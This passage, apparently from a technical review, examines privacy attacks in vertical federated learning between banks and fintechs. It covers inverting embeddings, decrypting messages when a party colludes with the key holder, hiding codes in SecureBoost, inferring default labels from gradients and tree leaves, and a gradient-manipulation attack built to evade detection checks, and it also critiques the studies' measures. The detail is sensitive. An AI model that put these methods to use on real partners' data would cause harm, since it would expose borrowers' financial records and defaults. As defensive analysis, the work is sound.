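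- An agency with similar records only must build a substitute for the bottom model, called a shadow model. It puts the shadow model in the fintech's place and adjusts it until the top model, which the agency owns, predicts the known labels well. It then trains the inverse network on the shadow model's embeddings.
- An agency with queries only invents records from the column names. It picks a category at random for each categorical attribute and a number from a plausible range for each amount, and passes the results through the fintech's model.
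- An agency with a few real records has obtained the fintech's data on a handful of customers in the project, for example from an insider. It pairs them with the embeddings it has already received.

The table shows the percentage of attribute values that each attacker recovered from the Taiwan credit data.

| What the agency has | Categories | Amounts | All values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records and queries | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
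| Similar records only | 97.1 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| A few real records | 92.2 | 94.8 | 93.8 |
| Queries only | 75.2 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| Nothing (random guessing) | | | 13.9 |

Yang and colleagues gave each party half of the attributes, trained the joint model on 80 per cent of the customers and attacked the other 20 per cent. These customers were therefore like new applicants, whose embeddings reach the agency when it scores them. The joint model performed reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.78.

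The high recovery rates are less surprising given the size of the embeddings. The fintech's bottom model turned about a dozen attributes into 100 numbers, so it did not have to discard any information. A simple network was also enough to reverse it. When Yang and colleagues cut the inverse network from three layers to one, the attacker that had only similar records still recovered 94.0 per cent of the values, and the attacker that had a few real records recovered 90.3 per cent.

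### How much of the 96 per cent comes from the embedding

The score for amounts depends on a generous definition of success. Yang and colleagues rescaled every amount to run from −1 to 1 and counted an estimate as right if it was within 0.2 of the truth, a tenth of the attribute's full range. If deposits run from 0 to 10,000, an estimate of 7,100 counts as right for a customer who has 8,000. The rule is much looser for lopsided attributes, such as the Taiwan amounts. If one customer has 1,000,000 and nearly everyone else has less than 50,000, the tolerance is 100,000, so an estimate of 20,000 counts as right for nearly everyone. *TimberStrike* (2025), an attack on federated tree models, uses the same kind of measure but sets each attribute's tolerance as a multiple of its standard deviation, which is stricter for lopsided data.

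Random guessing is also a weak baseline. An agency with similar records would know the most common value and could guess it every time. For skewed amounts, this would probably score far above 13.9 per cent without using any embeddings. Yang and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 96 per cent comes from the individual customer's embedding and how much from general knowledge of customers.

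The results for categorical attributes are better evidence, because an estimate of someone's education is either right or wrong, and no single value of an attribute like sex or education covers close to 97 per cent of customers.

*URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much weaker result from a very similar method. It compares several attacks on the Taiwan data, including one that trains a shadow model with the help of the top model, then trains a decoder to reverse it. The study standardised the attributes, so always guessing the average gives a squared error of about 1. The shadow-model attack had an error of 0.86, only slightly better. The two teams used different networks and training procedures, so their figures are not directly comparable. Part of the gap may also come from the measures, because guessing near the average for everyone does badly on squared error but well under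 a wide tolerance. The difference in measures can't explain the 97 per cent for categories, though.

### What a real agency could get hold of

An agency or credit bureau has files on many borrowers, but to attack the fintech it also needs the fintech's attributes, such as deposits and purchase counts, for people like the fintech's customers. It might get these from a sample the fintech shared in a pilot project, from another fintech client, or from a data broker. Such records would come from a different source or year and might define "deposits" differently. In the experiments, the similar records came from the same table as the victims' records, so they had no such differences. Yang and colleagues varied the number of similar records from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training set (60 to 6,000 customers here) and found that accuracy rose as the number increased.

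The attack that uses only similar records has another requirement, which is easy to miss in the experiment. To train the shadow model, the agency needs embeddings for the same people from every party except the fintech. The experiment had only two parties, so the attacker supplied these itself. In the three-party case that Yang and colleagues use to motivate the attack, the agency would have to ask the bank to run unfamiliar people's records through its bottom model. Yang and colleagues say this step requires the other participants' cooperation.

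Queries are hard to obtain, although Yang and colleagues consider it reasonable that the active party can query the fintech's model. In an ordinary scoring request the agency sends only an identifier, and the fintech looks up its own record for that person, so the agency cannot choose the attribute values. Yao and colleagues argue that any attempt to query a partner's model directly or slip records into its data would raise an alarm, and that firms usually forbid it. The attacker with queries only is also the weakest of the four on credit data, recovering only 26.6 per cent of the amounts. This is probably because it drew its invented amounts evenly from the whole range, while real ones are concentrated at the low end.

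The most realistic attacker already has a few real records. Some of the agency's employees are probably customers of the fintech and can read their own balances and purchases in its app. Yang and colleagues tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 known records. Accuracy rose with the number of records, but they report reasonable results even with 8. An agency's employees may not be typical of the fintech's customers, and no experiment has tested how much that would reduce accuracy.

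*HFIA* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a two-party split network, the party hosting the top model could infer sensitive attributes before training had finished, with 99 per cent accuracy in the best case. The attack also needed few known records as auxiliary data, less than 1 per cent of the total, which would be fewer than 300 customers in a table the size of the Taiwan data.

### A bank that has the decryption key

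Encrypted regression sends no readable embeddings, but the encryption protects the fintech only from parties without the key. Weng and colleagues tested what happens when the bank colludes with the coordinator, which holds the key. They used the default logistic regression in FATE, an open-source federated-learning framework developed by the Chinese online bank WeBank.

The bank in Hu and colleagues' proofs had to solve equations to find b, the fintech's weighted sum for each customer. A bank with the key can decrypt b directly, and the attack then goes as follows:

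1. During training, the bank saves the encrypted messages from the fintech and the fintech's gradients, which the coordinator decrypts in the normal course of the protocol.
2. The bank uses the key to decrypt the fintech's part for each customer in each round.
3. It compares the same customer's b in successive passes through the data. The customer's attributes have not changed, so any change in b comes from the change in the weights, which the bank can work out from the gradients.
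4. Each comparison gives one linear equation in the customer's attributes. With as many independent equations as attributes, the bank solves for the whole record.

For example, suppose the fintech has two attributes, deposits and purchases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between two passes, the weight on deposits rises by 0.02, the weight on purchases rises by 0.01, and a customer's b rises by 0.019. Between the next two, the weights rise by 0.01 and 0.03, and b rises by 0.017. So

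0.02 × deposits + 0.01 × purchases = 0.019

0.01 × deposits + 0.03 × purchases = 0.017

and the only solution is deposits of 0.8 and purchases of 0.3. If the second change in the weights had been 0.04 and 0.02, exactly twice the first, the second equation would only have repeated the first and the bank would have been stuck.

The attack's success therefore depends on how much the weight changes vary in direction. Weng and colleagues counted the independent equations after 100 passes. On the Taiwan data, the bank had enough to recover every attribute of every customer whenever the batch size was below 500. With larger batches it could fall short, probably because averaging over more customers makes successive weight changes more alike. This limit is far above the 13 customers per batch that a bank with 13 attributes can handle without the key, and ordinary batch sizes such as 256 are well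 below it.

The attack failed on a set of breast-cancer records, where the passive party held 20 attributes. Weng and colleagues suspect that this dataset has too many attributes for its few hundred patients. Credit files usually have far more rows than columns, so this failure offers lenders little reassurance. The effect of the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is less clear. Weng and colleagues write that smaller rates tend to produce more independent equations, but also that the full set appears only above a rate of 0.02. Their advice to use a small learning rate as a defence is consistent only with the finding about the 0.02 threshold.

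These experiments used FATE's code from 2020. Weng and colleagues aimed the attack at the protocol and expect it to work in other frameworks, but they tested only FATE. A project that uses a current version of FATE would need to check whether one party can still decrypt the fintech's individual messages, and whether that party can also see its gradients. The random masks in *Federated Machine Learning* would hide the gradients, but a key holder could still read each customer's b.

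### Hidden codes in SecureBoost

In SecureBoost, the bank sends the fintech two encrypted gradients for each customer and gets back only their sums for each bin. Weng and colleagues found a way for the bank to work out which customers are in each bin.

The attack exploits unused space in the encryption. FATE encrypted 1,024-bit numbers, but each gradient took up only 64 bits, so it filled the other 960 with zeros. A dishonest bank can replace some of those zeros with a code that identifies the customer. For example, if four customers have the codes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the decrypted sum for a bin ends in 1,010, the bin contains the second and fourth customers. The fintech cannot see the codes because it handles only encrypted numbers. The codes barely change the trees because they occupy the least significant digits.

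Simple codes like these run out quickly, so Weng and colleagues combined group numbers with random values to cover more people. With the smallest codes, the bank correctly placed every coded customer on all ten of the fintech's attributes, but only 1,860 customers in the Taiwan data had a code. Larger codes covered more people but were harder to separate. For one attribute, the bank correctly placed 3,156 customers, 47 per cent of those with a code, and at the largest setting the success rate fell as low as 5 per cent. The attack worked better when the fintech used many narrow bins, because each bin then contained fewer people.

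The bank learns the order of customers' values, for example that one person's deposits are in a higher bin than another's. To turn the bins into amounts, it needs some customers' true values. For an attribute with 33 bins, the bank could identify 11 per cent of the bin boundaries from five customers' true values, 56 per cent from 40 customers' and all of them from 320 customers'. For attributes with two or three bins, such as a yes-or-no category, five customers' values were enough.

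Weng and colleagues then trained a new credit model on the stolen information. Its accuracy was 81.23 per cent, the same as the original's, whether the bank knew 10 customers or 320. This is expected because a decision tree uses only the order of the values, which wrong boundaries do not change. The stolen order has commercial value, but it covers only customers in the training data, so the bank would still need the fintech to score a new applicant.

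### Working backwards from scores

The bank has much less information if the protocol reveals only the final score. In Luo and colleagues' generator attack, the bank makes up for this by combining the scores of many customers. It needs the complete trained model, including the fintech's part. A neural network, the generator, takes a customer's age and income and some random numbers, and outputs a guess at the deposits and purchases. The bank runs the known and guessed values through the joint model and compares the result with the true score. If the true score was 0.7 and the guess produces 0.5, the bank adjusts the generator to reduce the gap. After training on many customers, the generator produces guesses that fit both the scores and the bank's own data.

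Luo and colleagues tested the attack on 45,000 telemarketing records from a Portuguese bank, with 40 per cent of the attributes hidden and logistic regression as the joint model. Their generator had a squared error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for random guessing. Part of the random-guessing error comes from variation in the guesses, which were drawn either evenly from 0 to 1 or from a bell curve centred on 0.5. A bank that guessed 0.5 every time would have had an error of between 0.16 and 0.18, and the attack cuts that error by a quarter to a third. A squared error of 0.12 is a typical miss of 0.35, or about 3,500 if deposits range from 0 to 10,000.

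Most of that improvement came from the bank's own attributes. When Luo and colleagues removed them from the generator's input, the error rose to 0.17. When the bank searched for any values that matched the scores, without a generator, the error was 0.29, worse than random guessing. The attack was more accurate when the joint model was a neural network instead of a regression or a set of trees, and when the bank collected more scores.

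*Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) describes an attack in which the bank targets one customer at a time, without needing scores for many customers. The bank first assumes that all the fintech's attributes are zero, calculates the resulting score, and gradually adjusts the assumed values until the score matches the real one. On two datasets with many classes, satellite images and motor signals, this cut the error to between a third and a half of that of Luo and colleagues' equation method when 90 per cent of the attributes were hidden.

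Jiang and colleagues also attacked without access to the fintech's model, by building a shadow model from a few known records. For logistic regression, the bank has to find one weight per attribute for each class, and each known record gives it one equation per class. It therefore needs about as many known records as the fintech has attributes. A quarter as many, fewer than ten, gave a similar error in practice. Fewer than 25 were enough for small neural networks, but those tests used data with 6 and 11 classes. A default model returns one useful number per customer, so by the same count the bank would need several times as many records.

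On the Taiwan data, attacks that use only scores have done poorly. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues' attack had an error of 0.91, and Luo and colleagues' generator had an error of 1.18, which is worse than guessing the average. Yang and colleagues, using their own measure, found that Jiang and colleagues' attack recovered 41 per cent of the values and the generator 54 per cent, though the generator's result varied by about 26 points between runs. These results fit the proofs about scores. A fintech that sends unprotected embeddings is exposed to much more accurate attacks than one whose data reach the bank only through a default score.

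### Reconstruction from explanations

Banks often want to know why the model gave an applicant a low score. Luo and colleagues suggest that the firms could keep the model secret and give the bank an explanation of each score instead, but they leave open whether the explanations would leak data. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work outside federated learning in which an attacker inferred people's attributes from explanations based on Shapley values.

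A Shapley value is the amount that one attribute adds to a prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the attributes could be added. In a linear model with independent attributes, it equals the attribute's weight times the difference between the customer's value and the average. If a model gives deposits a weight of −0.25 per thousand and average deposits are 5,000, a customer with 8,000 gets a Shapley value of −0.25 × 3 = −0.75. A bank that knows the weight and the average can work back from −0.75 to the customer's 8,000.

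Reporting a Shapley value for each attribute removes the main obstacle to the equality solving attack. A default score gives the bank one equation for all of the fintech's attributes together, whereas these values give it one equation per attribute. Even without knowing the weight on deposits, the bank could rank its customers by deposits, though it would not know which end of the ranking was high. In a neural network or a set of trees, the relationship between an attribute and its Shapley value is less direct, and an attacker would need known records to learn it. A fintech can reduce the risk by reporting one combined contribution for all of its data, but the bank then has less to tell a rejected applicant.

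### Attackers who interfere with training

In most of these experiments, the attacker follows the protocol. *Active Gradient Manipulation for Privacy Breaching in Vertical Federated Learning* (Jeter, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may understate the threat, because a real attacker can deviate from it. The party with the labels can do this easily, since in a split network it calculates the gradients the fintech uses to update its bottom model.

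Yao and colleagues' own attack, URVFL, makes use of this. The bank needs complete records, including labels, for a separate group of people one-tenth the size of the training set, which is about 2,000 customers for the Taiwan data. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Before the joint training starts, the bank uses these records to train an encoder, which turns attributes into embeddings, and a decoder, which turns the embeddings back into attributes.
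2. During training, the bank replaces its top model with a network that learns to tell the encoder's embeddings from the fintech's. It sends the fintech gradients that push its bottom model to produce embeddings like the encoder's.
3. Once the fintech's model imitates the encoder, the bank runs the fintech's embeddings through the decoder.

The fintech therefore ends up with a model that the bank can reverse. On the Taiwan data, Yao and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.42 for URVFL, where guessing the average would score about 1. Before squaring, the typical error is about a third smaller than guessing the average would give. An earlier attack that also sends false gradients had a squared error of 0.50, and the best attack that follows the protocol had 0.53, so breaking the protocol helped only a little. On data about network traffic from connected devices, URVFL's squared error was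 1.38, which is worse than guessing the average.

URVFL's advantage is that it is hard to detect. Two existing methods look for false gradients by checking whether the gradients depend on the labels as they would in honest training. With one of these checks in place, the error of the earlier attack on the Taiwan data rose from 0.50 to 0.79. URVFL builds the labels into its false gradients, and its error did not change. A more basic problem in a partnership between a bank and a fintech is that both checks rely on the labels, which the fintech does not have.

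A fintech can also attack the bank's data. *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning* (Liu et al.) reconstructed the images held by the party with the labels, using a shadow model that imitates that party's behaviour. The reconstructions scored 0.51 for small photographs of objects and 0.59 for faces, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect copy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, which helps an attacker infer missing detail. The columns of a bank's customer file have no such pattern, so the result is weak evidence of how well a fintech could recover incomes.

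### What a divided public table can show

An experiment on a divided table can refute a general claim of safety. For example, a single-layer inverse network recovered most of a record from its embedding, which contradicts the claim that embeddings cannot be reversed. Such experiments can also show what makes an attack easier, because researchers can change the batch size or the number of known records while keeping everything else the same.

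These experiments are much less useful for estimating the risk in a particular project, mainly because the attacker's known records come from the same table as the victims' records. Jiang and colleagues also tried an attacker who made up records at random, and the attack was less accurate but still better than guessing. A real agency with data from another lender would probably do better than that attacker, but worse than one with records from the victims' own table.

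Splitting one issuer's columns between the two parties distorts the results in favor of the generator attack, which relies on correlations between the two firms' data. It affects Yang and colleagues' inverse network less, because that network uses only the fintech's embeddings and ignores the agency's own attributes. Their result may therefore carry over better to a partnership between a bank and an online shop, as long as the agency can find known records.

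A fintech can get a better estimate of the leakage by attacking its own model before it sends anything. It has the bottom model and the true records, so it can train an inverse network on 64 customers and measure how much of the other customers' data the network recovers. *BVFLMSP* (2026), a design for predicting patients' survival from split medical data, includes a reconstruction test of this type, with a shadow model and a decoder trained on public data. The defence by Dong and colleagues has the fintech imitate the attacker in this way. The fintech should set the error tolerance in money, for example within 500 of the true deposits, and compare the result with guessing the most common value for every customer.

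## Experiments in which the fintech learns who defaulted and who is a customer

The bank also needs to protect its default records, which serve as the training labels. They come from years of lending, and each one is a damaging fact about a named person. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* that a partner could sell stolen labels or use them to build a similar business. The bank never sends its labels, but the fintech cannot train its part of the model without messages that depend on them. The fintech also learns from the matching step which of its own customers deal with the bank.

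### The sign of a customer's gradient

In the simplest joint network, each firm's bottom model turns a customer's record into one number, and the bank adds the two numbers without running a top model. If the bank's number is a and the fintech's is b, the total is z = a + b and the probability of default is p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome is cross-entropy, with y = 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid:

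L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

To train its bottom model, the fintech needs the derivative of L with respect to b. By the chain rule, this is the product of two factors:

dL/dp = −y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p)

dp/db = p(1 − p)

Multiplying them gives −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p, which simplifies to

dL/db = p − y

Suppose the model gives a customer a default probability of 0.2. If the customer defaulted, the bank sends back a gradient of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If the customer repaid, it sends back 0.2. Since the predicted probability always lies between 0 and 1, the gradient is negative for every defaulter and positive for everyone else, however accurate the model is. The fintech knows which customer each gradient belongs to because both firms put their rows in the same order before training.

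The fintech can learn more from the size of the gradient. A value of −0.8 can only come from a defaulter with p = 0.2, so the total z must be ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. If the fintech's contribution to z for this customer was −0.5, the bank's was −0.886. The fintech thus learns the score that the bank computed for the customer from its private data.

Fu and colleagues extended the rule to more than two outcomes, where only the gradient for the true outcome is negative. The extended rule recovered every training label on all six of their datasets. None of the six holds credit records, but the derivation applies to any model with this loss. Encrypted logistic regression produces a gradient whose sign would also reveal the label, but the encryption keeps it unreadable. The rule works only on customers in the training data, because the bank returns no gradient when it scores a new applicant.

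### When the gradient passes through a top model

In a split network with a top model, the fintech sends an embedding of, say, 64 numbers and gets back a gradient of the same size. The gradient is (p − y) multiplied by a vector that describes how the top model's output responds to small changes in the embedding. The fintech cannot see that vector, so it can't read the sign of p − y directly from the gradient. In *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) found two ways to infer the labels anyway.

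Li and colleagues' size test uses the length of the gradient. They observed that the hidden vector has about the same length for both outcomes, so differences in gradient length come mainly from the gap between the predicted probability of default, p, and the actual outcome, y. When an outcome is rare, the model seldom predicts it with confidence. If the model gives a defaulter and a payer the same rating of 0.2, the gap is 0.8 for the defaulter and 0.2 for the payer, so the defaulter's gradient is about four times as long. The fintech ranks its customers by gradient length and assumes that those with the longest gradients defaulted.

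Li and colleagues show that the outcome doesn't have to be rare. Suppose half of all customers default, and a tenth of the payers have records that look just like a defaulter's. The best possible model gives the defaulters and these payers a default probability of 10/11. Every defaulter then has a gap of 1/11, while 90 per cent of the payers have no gap.

The size test makes mistakes with customers the model rates as risky. A payer rated at 0.7 has a gap of 0.7, while a defaulter with the same rating has a gap of only 0.3, so the fintech would rank the payer as more likely to have defaulted.

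The direction test avoids this problem. Two customers' gradients point in broadly the same direction if the customers had the same outcome, and in broadly opposite directions if they did not, because p − y changes sign. This requires the hidden vectors of any two customers to form an acute angle, which Li and colleagues found they did throughout training. In a batch of 100 customers with 22 defaulters, a payer's gradient points in broadly the same direction as 77 of the others, and a defaulter's as only 21. The fintech labels a customer a payer if the customer's gradient points in broadly the same direction as more than half of the others. It only has to know in advance that fewer people default than repay.

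A bank could defeat this majority vote by training on equal numbers of defaulters and payers. That would not stop a fintech that already knows one defaulter in the batch, because the fintech could compare every other gradient with that person's. Li and colleagues gave their attacker this knowledge when they measured the direction test.

They scored both tests with the AUC, which here measures how well the attacker ranks one outcome above the other. On Criteo, a large dataset on ad clicks, the size test stayed above 0.9 in the early training steps they examined, and the direction test reached 1, a perfect separation. Both tests scored close to 1 throughout training on photographs of skin lesions, of which 10 per cent showed cancer. Even the gradients in the first layer of the attacker's own network revealed the labels.

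Li and colleagues used no credit data, but their tests fit a default model closely because it also has two outcomes, one of them rare, and the direction test doesn't depend on how predictable the outcome is. The size test does depend on predictability, so its accuracy on a loan book is harder to estimate. The *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) uses a related principle, grouping gradients by similarity, or embeddings once training is over.

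### Finishing the model with a few known labels

The bank could hide the gradients from view and still leave the fintech with a useful by-product. Training adjusts the fintech's bottom model until its embeddings help to predict default, and the fintech keeps that model. Fu and colleagues' main attack turns it into a complete default model:

1. The fintech takes part in the joint training and follows every rule.
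2. It adds new layers to its trained bottom model, ending in an output for each outcome.
3. It collects the true labels of a few dozen customers.
4. It trains the extended model on these customers and on its unlabelled ones, for whom the model supplies provisional labels as it learns.

The table gives the percentage of labels that the attacker inferred correctly, with the joint model's performance for comparison. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, an inference counts as correct if the true label is among the attacker's top five guesses. The figures for breast tissue are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

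| Data | Outcomes | Known labels | Training records | New records | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 40 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 82.8 |
| CINIC-10 photographs | 10 | 40 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 400 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| Yahoo questions | 10 | 100 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Criteo advertising | 2 | 100 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Breast tissue images | 2 | 70 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 83.4 |

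Most of this ability came from the joint training. When Fu and colleagues gave the attacker the same 40 labels for CIFAR-10 but an untrained bottom model, it got 17 per cent of the training labels right, compared with 80 per cent with the trained model.

Criteo is the most similar of the six datasets to a credit file, since it mixes categories with amounts and has two outcomes. The attack came within about three percentage points of the joint model's accuracy there, but that accuracy was only 71 per cent. The attack barely worked when the attacker held an eighth of the attributes, and its accuracy exceeded 65 per cent when the attacker held more than 35 per cent of them.

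In the gradient tests, the fintech learns from the sign of a gradient whether a person actually defaulted. The completed model only estimates this from the fintech's own data about the person, so it will usually be wrong about a customer who defaulted unexpectedly. But it also works for people who were never in the training data. The fintech would have a credit score for all of its customers, which it could not have built without the bank's labels and could keep using after the partnership ended.

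Known labels are probably easier to get in lending than in most fields. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy them from its employees. A fintech that lends also has its own defaulters, some of whom will have stopped paying the bank at the same time.

A dishonest fintech can infer the bank's labels more accurately by making the joint model depend more on the fintech's data. In Fu and colleagues' version, the fintech takes larger steps than agreed when it updates its bottom model. The next step for a parameter grows if its last two updates point the same way and shrinks if they point in opposite ways. This raised the accuracy of the inferred labels on CINIC-10's training records from 72 to 78 per cent, but by only half a point on Criteo. The joint model's accuracy hardly changed, so the bank would have had little reason to suspect anything.

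### Attacks that need no known labels

In *LEA*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement for known labels and tested their attack on credit data. The fintech sorts its customers into as many groups as there are outcomes, using only the attributes it holds, and then has to match each group to an outcome. A default model has two possible matches, so the fintech trains two copies of its bottom model for one round each, labelling one group as the defaulters in the first copy and the other group as the defaulters in the second. It keeps the copy whose gradient is closer in direction to the real gradient from the joint training.

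On a set of breast-cancer records, the gradients were easy to tell apart. With a split neural network, the gradient from the correct assignment had a similarity of 0.87 to the real gradient, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the one from the wrong assignment had −0.70. The attack also assumes that the weights in the bank's top model start out positive. Programs commonly start with both positive and negative weights, and the attacker could then pick the wrong assignment.

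The Give-me-some-credit dataset covers 150,000 people and has 10 attributes, which were split evenly between the two sides. The attack took about 12 seconds and labelled 94.0 per cent of people correctly against a split neural network, 93.6 per cent against a network without a top model, and between 81 and 84 per cent against logistic regression.

These accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Jiang, Fu and colleagues report that repayers outnumber defaulters in this file by close to 10 to 1, so an attacker who guessed that everyone repays would be right about 91 per cent of the time without identifying a single defaulter. At a ratio of 14 to 1, the same guess would be right 93 per cent of the time. The regression results are worse than this guess, and the neural-network results are at best slightly better. An AUC or the share of defaulters found would show whether the attack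 can identify defaulters, but the published results give only accuracy.

Another reason to expect little from this attack on loans is that defaulters and payers have heavily overlapping records. Sorting customers into two groups works when the two outcomes correspond to visibly different records, as benign and malignant tumours do. If the fintech sorts people by balances and spending, it may simply separate rich customers from poor ones. Comparing gradients only tells the fintech which group is which, and Jiang, Fu and colleagues note that when one outcome is so much rarer than the other, the attacker can tell this from the sizes of the groups. The fintech could have made the grouping itself from its own data without joining the project.

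### When label inference fails

In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to attacks that rely on a trained bottom model. They argue that the bottom model mostly learns to describe the attributes, while the top model learns how that description relates to the labels, and that earlier attacks worked because the labels happened to match obvious differences between the records.

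They measured the mutual information between the labels and each layer's output, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Its peak in the top model was between 13 and 307 times its peak in the bottom models. They also offer a proof that mutual information must rise with every layer, but the proof assumes that the layers produce the label, when they produce only the model's prediction of what a borrower did. An embedding is computed from the fintech's attributes, so it cannot contain more information about actual defaults than the attributes do. Training can only make that information easier to extract, and the attack by Fu and colleagues depends on this.

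Liu, Xu and colleagues then kept the same records but changed the task. For images of handwritten digits, for example, the joint model had to learn whether the digit was odd or even instead of which digit it was. The score of the attack that completes the bottom model fell from 93.9 to 18.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that the high accuracy of such attacks is largely an illusion.

However, the 18.7 per cent is a rescaled accuracy, not the share of labels that the attacker got right. To compare tasks with different numbers of outcomes, Liu, Xu and colleagues divided the accuracy by the chance rate of the new task (50 per cent) and multiplied it by that of the original task (10 per cent). A perfect attack on the odd-or-even task would therefore score 20 per cent, and a score of 18.7 per cent means that the attacker got about 93 per cent of labels right. The attack hardly weakened on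 this two-outcome task, and most of the apparent collapse comes from the rescaling.

The study used only image data, so it does not show how well the attacks would work on loan data. Its underlying point still applies, because a fintech whose attributes barely predict default cannot infer labels well from its bottom model. But a bank is unlikely to pay for such attributes, so the fintechs worth partnering with are also the ones best placed to infer labels.

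The study by Liu, Xu and colleagues matters less for attacks on the gradients themselves. They found that the sign rule worked as well as before, but they consider it impractical because it needs access to gradients close to the final prediction and, in their view, generally works only for two outcomes. The second objection does not apply to a default model, which has two outcomes. Grouping gradients by similarity did badly even on the ten digits, sometimes worse than chance. That result does not contradict Li and colleagues, whose direction test uses the opposite signs that arise with two outcomes.

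### Customer groups in tree models

SecureBoost encrypts the gradients, so none of these gradient tests works on it. But it leaks labels through the unencrypted lists of customers that the firms exchange. The fintech must know which customers are in a group to split it further, so the bank sends their row numbers.

Suppose 220 of 1,000 customers defaulted, and the best first question, from the bank's data, is whether a customer has recently missed a payment. The answers divide the customers into a list of 150, of whom 100 defaulted, and a list of 850, of whom 120 defaulted. The fintech sees the two lists, but not the question or the number of defaulters on each. However, the algorithm chose this question because it separates defaulters from other customers. If the fintech guesses that everyone on the shorter list defaulted, it will be right for two-thirds of them, compared with 22% if it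 guessed the same about all 1,000 customers. Each further split refines the lists.

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, count a dozen published protocols that reveal these lists to all parties. Their attack combines the lists from many trees:

1. The fintech links any two customers who end up in the same leaf. It sees only the leaves produced by its own attributes.
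2. It gives links from early trees more weight, because later trees in a boosted model correct ever smaller errors and say less about the labels. Each tree counts for 0.6 times as much as the one before.
3. It uses a standard algorithm to find communities, meaning groups of customers with many links among themselves and few to others.
4. It sorts its customers into two groups, using both the communities and its own attributes.

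Takahashi and colleagues tested the attack on nine datasets, none about credit, using models of only five trees. They scored it with the V-measure, which is 0 if the groups reveal nothing about the labels and 1 if they match perfectly. For XGBoost models with two outcomes, the attack scored 0.74 on breast-cancer records, 0.34 on phishing websites and 0.22 on patients with Parkinson's disease. Sorting the records by the attacker's own attributes alone scored 0.55, 0.00 and 0.09. The lists therefore added information in each case, though the phishing result varied a lot between runs. The V-measure can't be converted into a number of exposed defaulters.

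Kang, Ren and colleagues (2024) test an attack that infers customers' labels in *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*. Several of them work at WeBank, which helped to develop SecureBoost. For each pair of customers, the attacker calculates the share of trees in which both land in the same leaf, so a pair that shares a leaf in 40 of 50 trees has a similarity of 0.8. It groups customers by this similarity and needs one known label per group to label the rest. The attack revealed up to 84 per cent of the labels. How much better this is than guessing depends on how unequal the outcomes were, since on a file with 22 per cent defaulters, guessing "repaid" for everyone would be right 78 per cent of the time.

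Kang and colleagues also trained ten models of 50 trees each and found that the link between leaves and labels was strongest in the first few trees and then fell sharply. A bank can therefore expect most of the label leakage early in training, so using fewer trees would not prevent it.

### What the matched customer list reveals

Before any of these attacks begins, most projects deliberately reveal which customers the two firms share, because private set intersection shows both firms the overlap. Sun and Yang (2021), in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, object that banks and hospitals are not allowed to reveal this.

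The bank can only train a credit model on people whose repayment it has observed, so the training list contains its borrowers, not everyone with an account. If the bank matches only these people, a fintech lender with 100,000 customers might learn, without any attack, that 30,000 of them have had a loan from this bank. It could use that to refuse them further credit or to offer them a cheaper loan.

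Matching on more people than the project needs would make this inference less accurate, but it would also reveal more of the bank's customers to the fintech. Yang, Chai and colleagues observe that existing matching methods fall short on either security or efficiency.

Sun and Yang's solution is to train on all customers of either firm. Their protocol uses a private set union to combine the two customer lists, so that each firm recognises its own rows but cannot tell which of them the other firm also holds. For rows that belong only to the other firm, the fintech fills in synthetic attributes and the bank synthetic labels. Sun and Yang report that the models remained about as useful as before on two real-world datasets.

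The invented labels keep the fintech from immediately picking out the people the bank doesn't know, as it could if the bank returned a gradient of zero for them. A fintech that reads the signs of the gradients gets a mixture of real and invented defaults, which it would have to tell apart before it could use any of them.

The amount of extra computation depends on how many customers the two firms share. If the bank and the fintech each have 100,000 customers and share 30,000, the union has 170,000 rows, so each pass through the data handles 5.7 times as many rows as it would after an ordinary intersection. In 82 per cent of these rows, one side's entries are invented. The increase would be far larger for a small fintech working with a large national bank. The noise from the invented rows could also weaken a default model more than it weakened the models Sun and Yang tested, because real defaulters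 are few.

Hardy and colleagues' encrypted row markers need no invented data. In this example, though, they would require slow encrypted arithmetic on 100,000 rows instead of 30,000, and the coordinator would become the party that knows which rows match.

Neither method hides anything once the model is in use, because the bank identifies the applicant to the fintech in each scoring request. If the fintech has no record of the applicant, the bank also learns that the person is not the fintech's customer.

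## Tests of technical protections and what they cost

A bank and a fintech can add noise to the messages they exchange, shorten the messages, make the final score less precise, or keep the whole calculation encrypted. Each measure alters one kind of message, so it stops only attackers who depend on that kind. Of the tests described below, only those by Yang and colleagues report both leakage and AUC on credit data.

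### Noise during training

Yang and colleagues tested four defences against their own attack, in which an agency trains an inverse network to turn the fintech's embeddings back into customer records. The first adds random noise to the gradients during training, and the second adds it to model outputs, presumably the embeddings. The third, PA-iMFL, combines local noise, random subsampling and a reset of gradient signs. The fourth, VFLDefender, comes from *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures* by Zhu, Chen and colleagues. It disturbs the gradients so that changes in one party's bottom model reveal less about the other party's data.

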